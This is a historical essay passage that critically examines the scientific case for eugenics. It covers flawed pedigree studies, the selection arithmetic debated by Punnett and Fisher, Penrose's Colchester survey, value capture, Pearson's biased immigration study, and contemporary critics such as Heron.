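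The way Goddard and Davenport identified carriers made their theory very hard to refute. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, they recorded both parents as carriers, although they had no test for carriers and no other evidence. Investigators then searched the family's history for a relative they could describe as feebleminded. If a feebleminded parent had both normal and feebleminded children, the other parent was also counted as a carrier. Almost the only result that could count against the theory was a normal child of two feebleminded parents, and the diagnosis was so loose that investigators could dispute even that. David Heron, a member of Pearson's laboratory, attacked these "fallacious methods of reasoning" in 1913, as the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* records.

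Even honest counts could mislead, because field workers found families through an affected child in an institution and so missed the carrier couples whose children were all unaffected. On average, one in four children of two carriers should be affected. But among carrier couples with exactly two children, nine in sixteen have no affected child, and in the remaining families an average of 57 per cent of the children are affected. Wilhelm Weinberg, a German physician, published a way of correcting for this bias in 1912, so a careful researcher could have known about the problem.

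The hardest fault to excuse was mistaking the effects of a shared environment for heredity. In 1916 Davenport published family pedigrees of pellagra as evidence of a hereditary factor. Pellagra damages the skin, the gut and the mind, and was then common among poor people in the American South. It is caused by a lack of niacin, a B vitamin, and runs in families because families eat the same food. Nobody had identified the vitamin in 1916, but Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service had already prevented pellagra in orphanages by improving the children's diet, and had produced it in prison volunteers by restricting theirs.

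Three years later Davenport explained "thalassophilia", or love of the sea, as a sex-linked recessive trait in the families of naval officers. The gene for a sex-linked trait lies on the X chromosome. A man has only one X, so he shows the trait if he inherits one copy of the variant, while a woman needs two. Such traits therefore appear mostly in men, but naval officers were all men because the navy did not commission women. A boy whose father and uncles were officers also had more obvious reasons than heredity to consider going to sea. And because a father passes his son a Y chromosome rather than his X, Davenport's theory required the mother to carry the variant whenever a son followed his father into the navy.

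Eugenicists knew that the standard remedy was a comparison group. In *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909), Pearson described investigators in a manufacturing town who had traced the families of several hundred mentally defective children. They found a great deal of alcoholism among the ancestors and concluded that drink was a chief cause of the defect. Pearson suggested that they also trace the families of normal children from the same school districts, because without that comparison nobody could tell whether the alcoholism was unusual. Fisher later objected that a pedigree study of paupers in East London had no control group and no data that could separate heredity from environment as a cause of poverty, according to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021).

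Geneticists also knew by then that many traits depend on several genes. Diane Paul, in her essay *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, notes that Pearson had suggested this in 1904 and the Harvard geneticist Edward East in 1910. Yet in 1917 East, relying on Goddard, wrote that feeblemindedness "is transmitted as a Mendelian recessive". In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's work, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* acknowledged the growing view that visible traits are complex, but called it "a question of secondary importance". He thought it more important that the defect was widespread, largely hereditary and a threat to the intelligence of the whole race. But the evidence that it was largely hereditary came from the same pedigrees.

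A single-gene theory of feeblemindedness was a reasonable guess in 1910, when Mendelism was new and had already explained several human traits. By the 1920s the theory needed better evidence than it had, and its defenders had little excuse for not knowing this. The thesis *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Morgan, 2024) compares Davenport with the geneticist T. H. Morgan and concludes that the two men understood science in substantially the same way. Davenport's 1928 article on crime fits this reading. According to Allen, Davenport first agreed that heredity and environment probably both contribute to every case, then spent the rest of the article on heredity.

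### How fast could selection work?

But if feeblemindedness were a simple recessive trait, as Goddard thought, how quickly would it become rarer once nobody who showed it had children?

The answer follows from a rule that Weinberg and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy published independently in 1908. Let q be the variant's frequency, meaning the share of all copies of the gene in the population that are the recessive variant. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, then:

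- a share q² of the population has two copies of the variant and shows the trait
- a share 2q(1 − q) has one copy, and these people are carriers
- a share (1 − q)² has none.

If the people who show the trait have no children, the parents of the next generation all come from the remaining 1 − q² of the population. Among these parents, only carriers have the variant, and it makes up half of their copies of the gene. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

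q₁ = q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

Turning both sides upside down gives 1/q₁ = 1/q + 1. Each generation of selection adds one to the reciprocal of the frequency, so after n generations, starting from q₀,

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n q₀)

The trait's incidence, or the share of people who show it, is then qₙ².

If a recessive trait affects one person in 100, the variant's starting frequency, q₀, is 0.1. A hundred people have 200 copies of the gene between them, and 20 of those are the variant. The one affected person has two, and eighteen carriers have one each. So 90 per cent of the variant copies are in people who look unaffected, and selection against the trait can't remove them.

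After one generation the frequency falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and the incidence falls by 17.4 per cent, from 100 people in 10,000 to about 83. After three generations the incidence has fallen by 41 per cent, to about 59. Progress then slows, because as a variant becomes rarer, a larger share of its copies is in carriers. Reducing the incidence to 1 in 10,000 requires a frequency of 0.01. The reciprocal of the frequency rises by 1 each generation, so going from 10 to 100 takes 90 generations, or more than 2,500 years.

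| | Starting from 1 in 100 | Starting from 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency of the variant | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Share of variants in carriers | 90% | 95% |
| Carriers as a share of the population | 18% | 10% |
| Fall in incidence after one generation | 17.4% | 10.1% |
| Fall after three generations | 41% | 26% |
| Generations to reach 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 82 |
| Generations to reach 1 in 100,000 | 306 | 298 |

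### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17 per cent

Reginald Punnett published the discouraging version of this calculation in 1917, after consulting Hardy. Aylward and McGuire (2025) set out his table in *Defective data*. Cutting the incidence from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, the next tenfold cut 68, and the one after that 216. The formula gives the same numbers. For the United States, Punnett took East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, and wrote that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would need "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years. The exact answer is 298 generations, so his figure was, if anything, too low.

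Opponents of sterilisation quoted Punnett's figures for years, but he had not meant to help them. He still thought a world without the feebleminded a "most desirable goal", and concluded that eugenicists would need some way of reaching it other than preventing births among the feebleminded. He suggested identifying the carriers and restricting their reproduction. He and East speculated that the variant might not be fully recessive, so carriers might show some detectable sign. But East estimated that about one American in ten was a carrier. To work quickly on Punnett's assumptions, a programme would have had to stop ten million people from having children, and nobody knew how to identify them.

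Fisher published his reply in *The Eugenics Review* in 1924, with the encouragement of the Eugenics Society's leaders. Most of it presented the same arithmetic differently. Instead of calculating how many generations each tenfold cut in incidence would take, as Punnett had, Fisher calculated how far the incidence would fall in each generation. He reported a fall of more than 17 per cent in the first and more than 40 per cent after three. Both men were right. A reader who wants to abolish a condition will find 90 generations hopeless, but one paying for asylums may think a sixth fewer patients well worth having.

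Fisher's choice of starting incidence helped his case. His figure of 17.4 per cent assumes that 1 person in 100 is affected, which is where Punnett's table began and is more than three times East's estimate for feeblemindedness. Fisher also gave a figure for 3 in 1,000, putting the fall at "over 11%". The formula gives 10.1 per cent. He may have divided the fall by the new incidence instead of the old one, which yields 11.3 per cent. The choice between 17 and 10 per cent mattered more than this slip, because the Eugenics Society printed the larger number in its campaign for a sterilisation bill.

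Other writers inflated Fisher's figure. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race*, a 1929 presidential address to a Bristol medical society, credits him with saying that adequate measures would probably reduce the numbers by a third in the first generation, which is about double the reduction he calculated.

Fisher's more original argument was about marriage. Punnett had assumed that people choose partners at random. Fisher thought this plainly false, because people mostly marry within their social class and "the feebleminded undoubtedly gravitate to the lowest social stratum". Pairing between similar people, which geneticists call assortative mating, puts a larger share of the copies of a recessive variant in affected people rather than carriers, so selection removes more copies.

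The effect can be large. Suppose 1 person in 100 is affected overall, but every copy of the variant is in the poorest tenth of the population, who marry only one another. Within that tenth, 1 person in 10 is affected and the variant's frequency is 0.32. Carriers then have 68 per cent of the copies instead of 90, and one generation of selection cuts the incidence by 42 per cent instead of 17. Real classes were never so closed, but Fisher was right about the direction.

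His evidence that the variants were concentrated in this way was much weaker. It came from Goddard's data, which Leonard Darwin had sent him. One would also expect feeblemindedness to cluster among the poor if poverty caused some of it, or if officials applied the label more readily to poor people. The whole exchange depended on Goddard's work at Vineland. East had taken the recessive theory from Goddard, Punnett took it from East, and Fisher answered Punnett with more of Goddard's figures.

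Fisher was more careful about the theory than the people who used his 17 per cent figure. In the same article he wrote that it would be "extremely rash" to assume only one main factor, and that no responsible authority thought all cases were genetically alike. He later told the Eugenics Society's general secretary, C. P. Blacker, that he had meant the figure only as an academic calculation, to correct others' misleading use of Punnett. Blacker complained that he could not find out what figure Fisher would defend as achievable in practice.

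Asylum doctors could check Fisher's figure against their patients' parentage. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold estimated that only about one in twenty certified defectives had a certified parent. Sterilising every certified person could therefore prevent at most 5 per cent of cases, and he called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". Under the recessive theory, the share with an affected parent should also have been much higher than Tredgold's estimate. With random mating, the chance that an affected person has at least one affected parent is 2q − q², where q is the frequency of the recessive gene. That comes to 19 per cent if 1 person in 100 is affected, and 11 per cent if 3 in 1,000 are. Assortative mating would raise both numbers. Part of the gap could have arisen because officials had certified fewer people in the parents' generation.

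By the mid-1920s some doctors openly doubted that mental deficiency was a recessive trait. *The British Medical Association and the Prevention of Mental Deficiency*, an article in the journal *Mental Welfare*, reports that one speaker believed most mental deficiency was inherited but viewed the recessive theory "with the gravest doubt".

### Penrose at Colchester

Lionel Penrose made the most thorough attempt of the period to find out what caused mental deficiency. In 1931 he became research medical officer at the Royal Eastern Counties Institution in Colchester, where he studied 1,280 patients and their families over the next seven years. The British government's Medical Research Council published the results in 1938.

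Goddard had treated feeblemindedness as one trait and looked for its pattern of inheritance. In the Colchester Survey, Penrose instead examined the patients clinically, tried to separate their different conditions, and only then asked what caused each one. He found that some patients had rare disorders that followed Mendel's rules, some had been harmed by their environment, and many cases involved both heredity and environment. Haldane later wrote that the survey had been the first concrete demonstration that mental defect could come from "a vast variety of different causes". In *Heredity and Politics* (1938), published in the same year as the survey, he had warned that the facts of human heredity were "far less simple than many people think".

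Some of the causes really were recessive, but even a recessive condition can sometimes be treated. People with phenylketonuria, or PKU, inherit two copies of a variant that leaves them unable to break down phenylalanine, a component of protein in food, which then builds up and damages the brain. Penrose's work on PKU in the 1930s led him to stress that environment matters even in a Mendelian disease. In the 1950s, doctors began to prevent most of the damage by putting affected babies on a special diet.

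PKU is also rare. It affects about 1 person in 10,000 in many European populations, so preventing all affected people from having children would lower the incidence by only 2 per cent in a generation. Bodmer and colleagues point out more generally that Punnett used far too high a frequency for a trait with a single recessive cause. Feeblemindedness looked common enough for selection to work because the label covered many conditions. Once researchers separated them, each of the recessive ones was too rare for selection to do much.

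The number of such conditions also made them harder to breed out. In his inaugural lecture at University College London, Penrose (1946) estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. Punnett's plan to restrict carriers would have covered most of the population if applied to every such condition.

Most people whom officials called feebleminded had no identifiable disease and were at the low end of the normal range of intelligence. To study them, Penrose used statistical methods that Fisher had invented. In his 1918 paper, Fisher had divided the variation in a trait into components. Some variation is additive, meaning that each copy of a variant raises or lowers the trait by a fixed amount, whatever the other copy is. Some comes from dominance, because a recessive variant has its full effect only when a person has two copies. Some comes from differences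 in environment. Selection works mainly on additive variation, because additive effects pass most dependably from parent to child. Fisher had concluded that environment mattered very little, and he regarded this as good news for eugenics, because if it were true, lasting improvement could come only from changing who had children.

Penrose re-examined the correlations between relatives. If all the variation in a trait is additive and people pair at random, the correlation between parents and children should be 0.5. The measured correlations for intelligence were close to 0.5, and many people took this as strong evidence for heredity. Penrose replied that the correlations were "nowhere near" what the additive theory predicted.

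Assortative mating helps to explain why. Husbands and wives tend to resemble each other in intelligence, so a child should resemble each parent more closely than if the parents had paired at random. If spouses correlate at r, the purely additive theory predicts a parent-child correlation of (1 + r)/2, which is 0.75 when r is 0.5. A measured value of 0.5 is well below that, which leaves room for dominance and environment. Penrose did not think dominance could account for much of the gap, because geneticists generally believed that most of the common variants affecting normal intelligence were additive. He added that relatives also share a home, so the purely genetic correlations were probably lower than the measured ones. In 1924 Fisher had used assortative mating to make selection look more effective, but it also weakened the evidence from these correlations that there was much genetic variation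 for selection to act on.

None of this ruled out an influence of heredity on intelligence, and Penrose did not claim otherwise. His conclusion was about policy. He wrote in 1949 that a slight improvement in the environment within one generation "could easily swamp any effect" of the differences in birth rates that worried eugenicists. Aylward and colleagues find this ironic, because Fisher had developed the methods partly to support eugenics. They also warn that better genetics did not always count against eugenics. In 1924 Fisher's more realistic assumptions had made it look more promising than Punnett's simple ones.

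### Did eugenics rest on an elementary mistake?

Diane Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer have asked whether eugenics rested on an elementary mistake, namely overlooking unaffected carriers. In a common account, early eugenicists expected to eliminate feeblemindedness within a generation or two, and geneticists withdrew their support once the Hardy–Weinberg rule showed that most of the variants were in carriers and would remain even if affected people had no children.

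Some eugenicists did overestimate what one generation of segregation could achieve. Davenport promised in 1912 that if society segregated its defective and antisocial members for one generation, the next "crop of defectives will be reduced to practically nothing". On his own theory that the defects were recessive, if 1 person in 100 was affected, the next generation would still have had more than four-fifths as many cases. According to Paul, eugenicists had effectively abandoned such promises by the early 1920s, because geneticists understood the error well by then.

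But she found no committed eugenicist who gave up the cause because of it, and she argues that the arithmetic gave them no reason to. They did not think feeblemindedness was rare, and Fisher had shown that selection against a common recessive trait makes real progress at first. They also did not need to eliminate every case. Even Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the carrier problem to the public, wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain". Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* finds that most geneticists still thought affected people should not have children, although they knew that sterilisation would barely reduce the incidence.

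Paul is right that the formula could not settle the matter. If a trait is recessive, officials can tell who has it and its incidence is known, a government can use the formula to calculate how much a policy would achieve. Feeblemindedness was not a recessive trait, and nobody had established the other two conditions. Pearson's control group or T. H. Morgan's demand for a definition would easily have exposed these failures of evidence, which weakened the scientific case far more than any error in algebra.

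The formula also left out the normal children whose births sterilisation would prevent. In *Sterilization of the Unfit*, a report of a discussion among doctors, A. G. Morison quoted figures showing that only a third of the children in mentally defective families were themselves deficient. He reckoned that to prevent a hundred such births, doctors would also have to prevent the births of two hundred normal children. H. H. Carleton objected instead that the trait was probably recessive, and called sterilisation "merely pruning the periphery".

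## How did the wish to reduce suffering become a programme to prevent births?

Galton presented eugenics as a kinder alternative to natural selection. In his view, natural selection meant that large numbers of weak people were born and many of them died early. People who felt pity could achieve the same result more gently by ensuring that fewer weak people were born. In *Memories of My Life*, Galton argued that charity helps individuals and statesmanship helps the nation, but eugenics helps both.

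Pearson had to defend a version of this idea when a medical weekly reported that he disapproved of efforts to reduce infant deaths. In *The Cavendish Lecture*, a letter to the editor, Pearson (1912) denied this. He wrote that everyone who was born had a right to live, but not everyone had a right to have children. He called this the "better-not-born" principle and complained that an opponent was misrepresenting it as "better dead".

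Avoiding a birth to prevent suffering can be humane in particular cases. A couple who have watched one child die of a hereditary disease may well decide against having another. But applying this principle to a whole population means judging in advance whose children will have bad lives, and officials had no way to measure that. Eugenicists instead used births in each social class, scores on mental tests, and the cost of keeping people in institutions, and presented each as a stand-in for the health and happiness of future people.

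### What value capture is

In value capture, a simplified version of something people care about comes to govern their decisions in its place. The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives the example of a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to the counts on their Fitbits. He sets three conditions:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
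- Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
- That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the area concerned.

People can be captured willingly, as many Fitbit owners are. But using a measure isn't enough to count as capture, because Nguyen excludes proxies that people keep "under full reflective control". Someone who counts steps for her health, checks every few months whether she feels better, and stops counting if she doesn't is still in control of the measure.

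He also describes "application capture", in which people still state their original values but make each decision by the measure. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every paper she writes by its citations. This is the form to look for in eugenics, because eugenicists never stopped talking about health and human improvement.

Several other things can look like value capture. In value drift, people's values change gradually, even without an outside measure. When outside interests capture an institution, as when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, the staff may know that they have abandoned its purpose. A prejudiced person ranks people before measuring anything, then picks a measure that matches the ranking.

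People's reasons for relying on a measure are easiest to tell apart when it produces an unwelcome result. Someone who treats the measure as the goal follows it anyway, someone who uses it as a proxy goes back to the original aim and asks what went wrong, and a prejudiced person looks for a different measure.

### Births counted by class

In his 1904 lecture, Galton stated a fairly generous aim. Eugenics should see each class or sect represented by its best specimens, and then leave them "to work out their common civilization in their own way". He thought society would be very dull if everyone resembled Marcus Aurelius. His definition also covered influences that develop people's inborn qualities, which could include food and schooling, but he set those aside in the next sentence.

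Robert Hutchison, a physician in Galton's audience, said that the children he saw in hospital were not such bad raw material, and that if he had a free hand in feeding them he would guarantee "quite a satisfactory race". Galton's programme had no place for that kind of evidence. He asked instead for research into how many children the various classes had, with the classes ranked by "civic usefulness".

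Galton had worked out how to do the ranking three years earlier, in a lecture he reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (Galton, 1909). He assumed that "civic worth" follows a bell curve, as height roughly does, and divided the curve into lettered classes from worst to best. He did this before saying what civic worth was, adding in brackets "however that term may be defined".

To place real people on his bell curve of civic worth, Galton used the social investigator Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted the population mainly by earnings and regularity of work. He put men earning 22 to 30 shillings a week in the "mediocre class". He put casual labourers, whom Booth called very poor, among the "undesirables" with criminals and loafers. Galton split and regrouped Booth's classes to match his own, then reported a fair fit. But anyone can divide a ranked list into groups that fit a bell curve,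 so the fit was no evidence that a man's wage measured his worth.

At this stage the ranking led Galton to favour encouraging births. He calculated that 35 fathers in the top class would have six top-class sons, while 2,500 fathers from just above the average would have only three. Per father, the top class produced 143 times as many top-class sons. He therefore thought that raising the birth rate of the best was "far more important" than lowering that of the worst, and proposed diplomas, dowries and good housing for promising young couples.

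Within a few years he had reversed the order, and most of the movement's laws dealt with the supposed worst. The novelist H. G. Wells had argued for this at the 1904 meeting. He doubted that anyone could identify superior people, since the sons of judges have advantages unrelated to heredity, and he suspected that many criminals were the brightest members of families living in impossible conditions. He still concluded that improvement lay in "the sterilization of failures", but did not explain how anyone would identify the failures.

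The reversal probably happened partly for administrative reasons. Galton wanted to find the best young people through votes by students and tutors, medical examinations and a committee to weigh the results. Eugenicists could more easily identify people to stop from having children, because asylums and special schools already had lists of names.

In Britain, the counts of births by class also drove financial policy, including the campaign for tax rebates that would favour middle-class parents. As a student, Fisher warned that the birth rate of "the most valuable classes" was well below the average. Bodmer and colleagues find that this worry dominated his eugenic work for the next twenty to twenty-five years. He counted even skilled labourers among the lower classes. As a remedy, he proposed family allowances.

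Penrose made fun of this approach in a paper read to the Eugenics Society in 1949. The Society's members worried about a "social problem group" of very poor families, who supposedly had far too many children. Penrose pointed out that biological fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce. By that standard the problem group was fitter than the people who looked down on it, and, as Aylward and colleagues quote him, "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory".

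Eugenicists used "fit" in two senses. They took the word from evolutionary biology, where it describes success in leaving descendants, and applied it to people of whom they approved. By the biological definition, slum parents who raised large families were fit, but eugenicists treated those families as a threat because they had already judged the parents inferior. Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, object to a modern term for the same worry. A demographer can establish that one group has more children than another, but to call the result a decline she has to decide which group is better.

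### Scores on mental tests

The French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced his intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. He warned against treating a child's score as fixed. Goddard brought the test to Vineland in 1908 and used the scores to grade people by "mental age", coining the word "moron" for the highest grade of feeblemindedness. The test came to be used to decide whom to confine.

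In California, staff used such scores to help decide whom to sterilise. The teenage girl whom the Utah hospital sterilised as a "moron" had reported abuse, but that grade contained no information about it. Anyone trying to reduce her suffering would have started with the abuse.

Nguyen describes a modern parallel in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining how much a single number leaves out, but governments largely ignored the report and competed over the ranking. American institutions treated Binet's warning in much the same way. The people who used his test there had not designed it and did not have to think about what it missed.

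### The cost of care

Galton also brought money into the calculation. The statistician William Farr had valued the baby of an Essex labourer at five pounds, the child's likely lifetime earnings minus the cost of keeping him in childhood and old age. Galton reckoned that a baby from the highest class would be worth thousands. An actuary could then work out how much the nation might reasonably spend on helping the right couples to have children.

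Later eugenicists applied the same kind of accounting to people in institutions. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported in 1930 that the chief claim for sterilisation was that it would reduce the numbers of the insane and defective and so relieve the public of "the burden of their maintenance". Fisher had combined the financial and humane arguments in his 1924 article, claiming that sterilisation would reduce "the load of public expenditure and personal misery" by over 17 per cent in a generation (quoted in Aylward and McGuire).

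That phrase implies that misery rises and falls with the number of patients, as the cost of keeping them does, but nobody had measured the misery. Penrose, who played with his patients with Down syndrome and listened to them, believed that they had "a secret source of joy". The calculation also left out any distress the operation would cause the people who underwent it.

Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Eugenics Society's files for 1930 to 1936. Only nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and wanted to avoid passing on a condition. Others feared that another pregnancy would endanger a wife's health, or wanted something more reliable than the birth control they could get. The society insisted that sterilisation was no substitute for birth control, though the operation might have spared such couples a good deal of suffering.

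The society seems to have used Fisher's percentage to persuade other people, not to decide its own position. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, called the figure "one of the chief weapons at our disposal" and asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors. When asylum doctors attacked the number, the society cut it from the next edition of its own pamphlet and continued its campaign.

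After Parliament rejected its bill in 1931, the society changed its argument. Its general secretary, C. P. Blacker, had been corresponding with a working man, Mr H, who had malformed hands and feet and a child with almost the same condition. Mr H wanted to be sterilised but could not afford it, so members of the society's council paid. Blacker then drafted a letter for him to send to the newspapers. It presented sterilisation as a privilege of the rich that the poor should share. The society reprinted the letter as a leaflet throughout the 1930s.

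In under two years, its argument for legalising sterilisation had changed from reducing the number of defectives to fairness between rich and poor. Mallet and Blacker would have had trouble giving up the first argument if that number had been their main concern. They seem to have been attached to the policy itself, and they used whichever argument worked.

### Pearson's study of Jewish schoolchildren

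Pearson promised that his programme for eugenics would "desert verbal discussion for statistical facts" (quoted in a 1909 notice of *The Groundwork of Eugenics*). His best-known attempt to apply this approach to immigration went badly wrong. In 1910 he and his colleague Margaret Moul studied hundreds of children at the Jews' Free School in East London, most of them from families that had recently fled Russia and Poland. They began publishing the results in 1925 in the *Annals of Eugenics*, which Pearson had just founded. The statisticians Delzell and Poliak re-examined the data in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics* (2012).

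Pearson and Moul asked whether Britain should allow "indiscriminate immigration". They argued that testing each immigrant's health and intelligence might not be enough, because people who passed could still fail to adapt to the climate or to assimilate. They added that it might be unwise to disregard race. They set out to find whether the Jewish children they studied differed from others in intelligence, health and cleanliness.

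The children's own teachers rated their intelligence on a seven-point scale that Pearson had designed. He said that the scale measured "innate mental power, not … acquired knowledge" but cited no evidence for this. He compared the results with ratings that teachers in other schools had given to non-Jewish children, often years apart. But a teacher judges a pupil against the others in the class, so a "dull" child in one school might count as "intelligent" in another. In 1909 Pearson himself had told investigators to compare defective children with normal ones from the same school districts.

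He and Moul also looked for a link between the parents' literacy and the children's intelligence. They first used all the categories and found nothing significant. They then merged the seven intelligence ratings and the three levels of parental literacy into two groups each.

| | Both parents literate | One or both illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| Boys rated "intelligent" or better | 164 of 286 (57%) | 155 of 321 (48%) |
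| Girls rated "intelligent" or better | 94 of 263 (36%) | 90 of 296 (30%) |

Delzell and Poliak calculate that if there were no link, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the boys' about 3 times in 100, and one at least as large as the girls' about 21 times in 100. Merging categories after a first test has failed also makes a chance result more likely. The evidence was weak for boys and close to nil for girls, yet Pearson and Moul wrote that the boys' result "confirms" the girls'.

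They accepted that the link was slight, and that excluding illiterate immigrants would hardly raise the intelligence of the next generation. They could have taken this as a reason to let those immigrants in, but they stopped judging them by their children's ability and asked instead whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen.

The same thing happened with tuberculosis. The Jewish children had healthier neck glands than non-Jewish children, which suggested some resistance to the disease. London figures also showed a lower death rate among Jews, at 13.3 per 10,000 compared with 17.9 among others. Pearson and Moul objected that the figures might not allow for age, and that one district could not represent all the Jews in London, although their own sample came from one school. They cited older figures from two Polish towns, where the Jewish death rates were 20.5 and 30.6, but gave no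 rates for the towns' other inhabitants. They also argued that fewer deaths might only mean that Jews had a milder and more chronic form of the disease, and that a chronically ill population "may be less efficient" than one with a higher death rate.

By that reasoning, both high and low death rates counted against Jewish immigrants. Pearson and Moul concluded that the Jewish children were on average "somewhat inferior physically and mentally". They admitted that some had done brilliantly, but remarked that no cattle breeder would buy a whole herd for one or two fine animals.

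They insisted they had no bias and said they had studied Jews because Jews were the main immigrants of the day and the material was available. Readers of *The Jewish Chronicle* were not persuaded. One asked whether the scale could work for children who spoke Yiddish at home. A rabbi suggested that the mind "tends eagerly to find what it seeks".

In 1927 Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes published a better study. They gave standardised tests to Jewish and non-Jewish children of similar social class who were taught together at several schools. The Jewish children did better in many of the categories, and also on Pearson's own scale. There were too few children at each age to establish a general Jewish advantage, but the results undermined Pearson's claim of inferiority. The study also showed that he could have made a fair comparison with the methods of the time.

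Pearson kept his preferred policy and changed the standard whenever his measurements did not support it. If he had followed the measurements, he would have counted the immigrants' healthy glands and low death rate in their favour.

### Was the ranking there from the start?

Eugenicists in general may have wanted to rank people by class and race all along, and appealed to health and happiness to make the ranking attractive. The Victorian Web takes roughly this view, and accuses Galton of "deliberate subterfuge" for presenting divisive policies in benign language. Aylward and colleagues report that the biologist Lancelot Hogben dismissed the Eugenics Society as a home for snobs, antisemites and racists who also stood in the way of better schooling.

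Much of the evidence supports this. Galton ranked races and classes in the same lectures in which he praised human variety. In his inaugural lecture, Penrose found a narrow conception of eugenics "at the outset", in a passage that seemed to call for faster natural selection between races, and a broader one in Galton's letters to Bateson, where the goal was a slow improvement of humanity in general. The charge of subterfuge is harder to support, because Galton hid so little. He printed the workers' wages beside his table of civic worth, and seems to have thought any sensible reader would agree.

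The socialists and reformers are the main difficulty for this view. Haldane was open all his life to guiding human evolution scientifically, but he refused to assume that heredity explained the mental differences between the children of rich and poor. Julian Huxley campaigned for the Eugenics Society while rejecting much of its class bias. So a person could hold the aim without ranking the classes. But these men still ranked people by ability, and their example can't show that Galton or Pearson began with a purer form of the aim and then lost it.

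Prejudice better explains Pearson's immigration study and the alarm over birth rates by class, because in both the ranking came before the data. Fisher's case is less clear. In the student talk where he worried about the "most valuable classes", he also said that it was of the utmost importance to find talented men "from whatever class they may be born in". He then spent two decades working on the birth rates of whole classes. That looks like application capture, with class used as a proxy for talent, but he had ranked the classes from the start.

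Capture is most plausible for doctors and officials who used scales that others had made. A hospital doctor could grade a patient by test score without holding any theory about race or class. The officials in Vienna who inferred biological quality from economic worth had let a measure of cost define good heredity. Capture and prejudice could also work together. Galton's view of the London poor shaped his scale of civic worth, but someone who did not share that view could still apply a similar scale in good faith.

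## How strong was the dissent, and how was it handled?

Critics found most of the faults in the case for eugenics while the movement was still growing. What became of their objections depended a good deal on who the critics were and whether they spoke in public.

### Heron's attack on the American data

The most detailed early attack came from a fellow eugenicist, David Heron of Pearson's laboratory in London. He wrote his 1913 pamphlet on American studies of mental defect because he wanted eugenics to succeed and feared that such work would put it "entirely outside the pale of true science". As Allen quotes him, Heron charged that the Americans had collected their data with "a decided bias in favour of a particular theory of heredity" and presented them with "extraordinary carelessness".

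He took his examples from the Americans' own publications, and the Legacies of Eugenics project lists several. Field workers had instructions to "make a special search" for the relatives that the Mendelian theory required. In tables by Davenport and his colleague Weeks, people who had "died early" also appeared as married, with twelve children. Davenport counted alcoholism as normal, as a latent defect or as an open one, whichever fit his theory.

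Heron also counted children who were not defective although both their parents were, an outcome the recessive theory ruled out. In one set of American data he found 10 such exceptions in 112 cases, and in another 15 in 22. A few wrong diagnoses could account for the exceptions in the first set, but hardly for those in the second, where they outnumber the cases that fit.

Heron thought the mistake was dangerous because Davenport's side was already advising that "weakness should marry strength". If mental defect were recessive, such marriages would produce carriers and hide the defect for generations. Heron objected as a eugenicist who wanted better rules about who should marry, and he did not question whether there should be any.

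Pearson's laboratory followed this with two more papers in 1914. For the first, Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm used a version of Binet's test to compare 301 children from special classes in Stockholm with 261 from ordinary ones. If a single gene caused mental defect, the scores should have formed two fairly distinct groups. But over 60 per cent of the supposedly defective children had scores that also occurred among the normal children, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Pearson and Jaederholm suspected that schools had put many of these children in special classes because of physical defects, poor self-control or bad habits. They suggested calling them "social inefficients" instead of mental defectives.

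Pearson had shown that there was no natural boundary between defective and normal children. He responded by asking experts to agree on where to draw one, though his finding could have been an argument for leaving the children alone. In the full title of the third paper, which the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* gives, he called for standard judgements of the grade of social inefficiency "which shall involve segregation".

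Davenport answered Heron in a two-page article in *Science* in November 1913, *A reply to Dr. Heron's strictures*. A few months later the Eugenics Record Office printed a 43-page *Reply to the criticism of recent American work by Dr. Heron* (1914), in which Davenport defended his methods and the psychiatrist Aaron Rosanoff made the case for Mendelian inheritance of nervous disorders. Neither man gave up the theory. Ludmerer finds that Davenport was still attributing temperament, intelligence and mental illness to single genes when he died in 1944.

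Colleagues who admired Davenport noticed how badly he took criticism. E. Carleton MacDowell, who had worked beside him for decades, thought him profoundly hypersensitive to it. Oscar Riddle, another biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, wrote that opposition made Davenport defensive when he should have looked for better evidence. Morgan, whose thesis on Davenport quotes both men, points out that leading eugenicists usually answered their scientific critics in scientific language. Someone who came across the exchange with Heron would therefore have seen a technical dispute over tables between two sets of experts.

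In *The failure of a scientific critique* (1998), Hamish Spencer and Diane Paul point out that Heron and Pearson identified most of Davenport and Goddard's errors in print within a year or two. Some historians had assumed that later advances in genetics exposed the errors, and others had assumed only that people at the time could have found them. Spencer and Paul conclude that a scientific critique needs more than being right to succeed, because it also has "social prerequisites".

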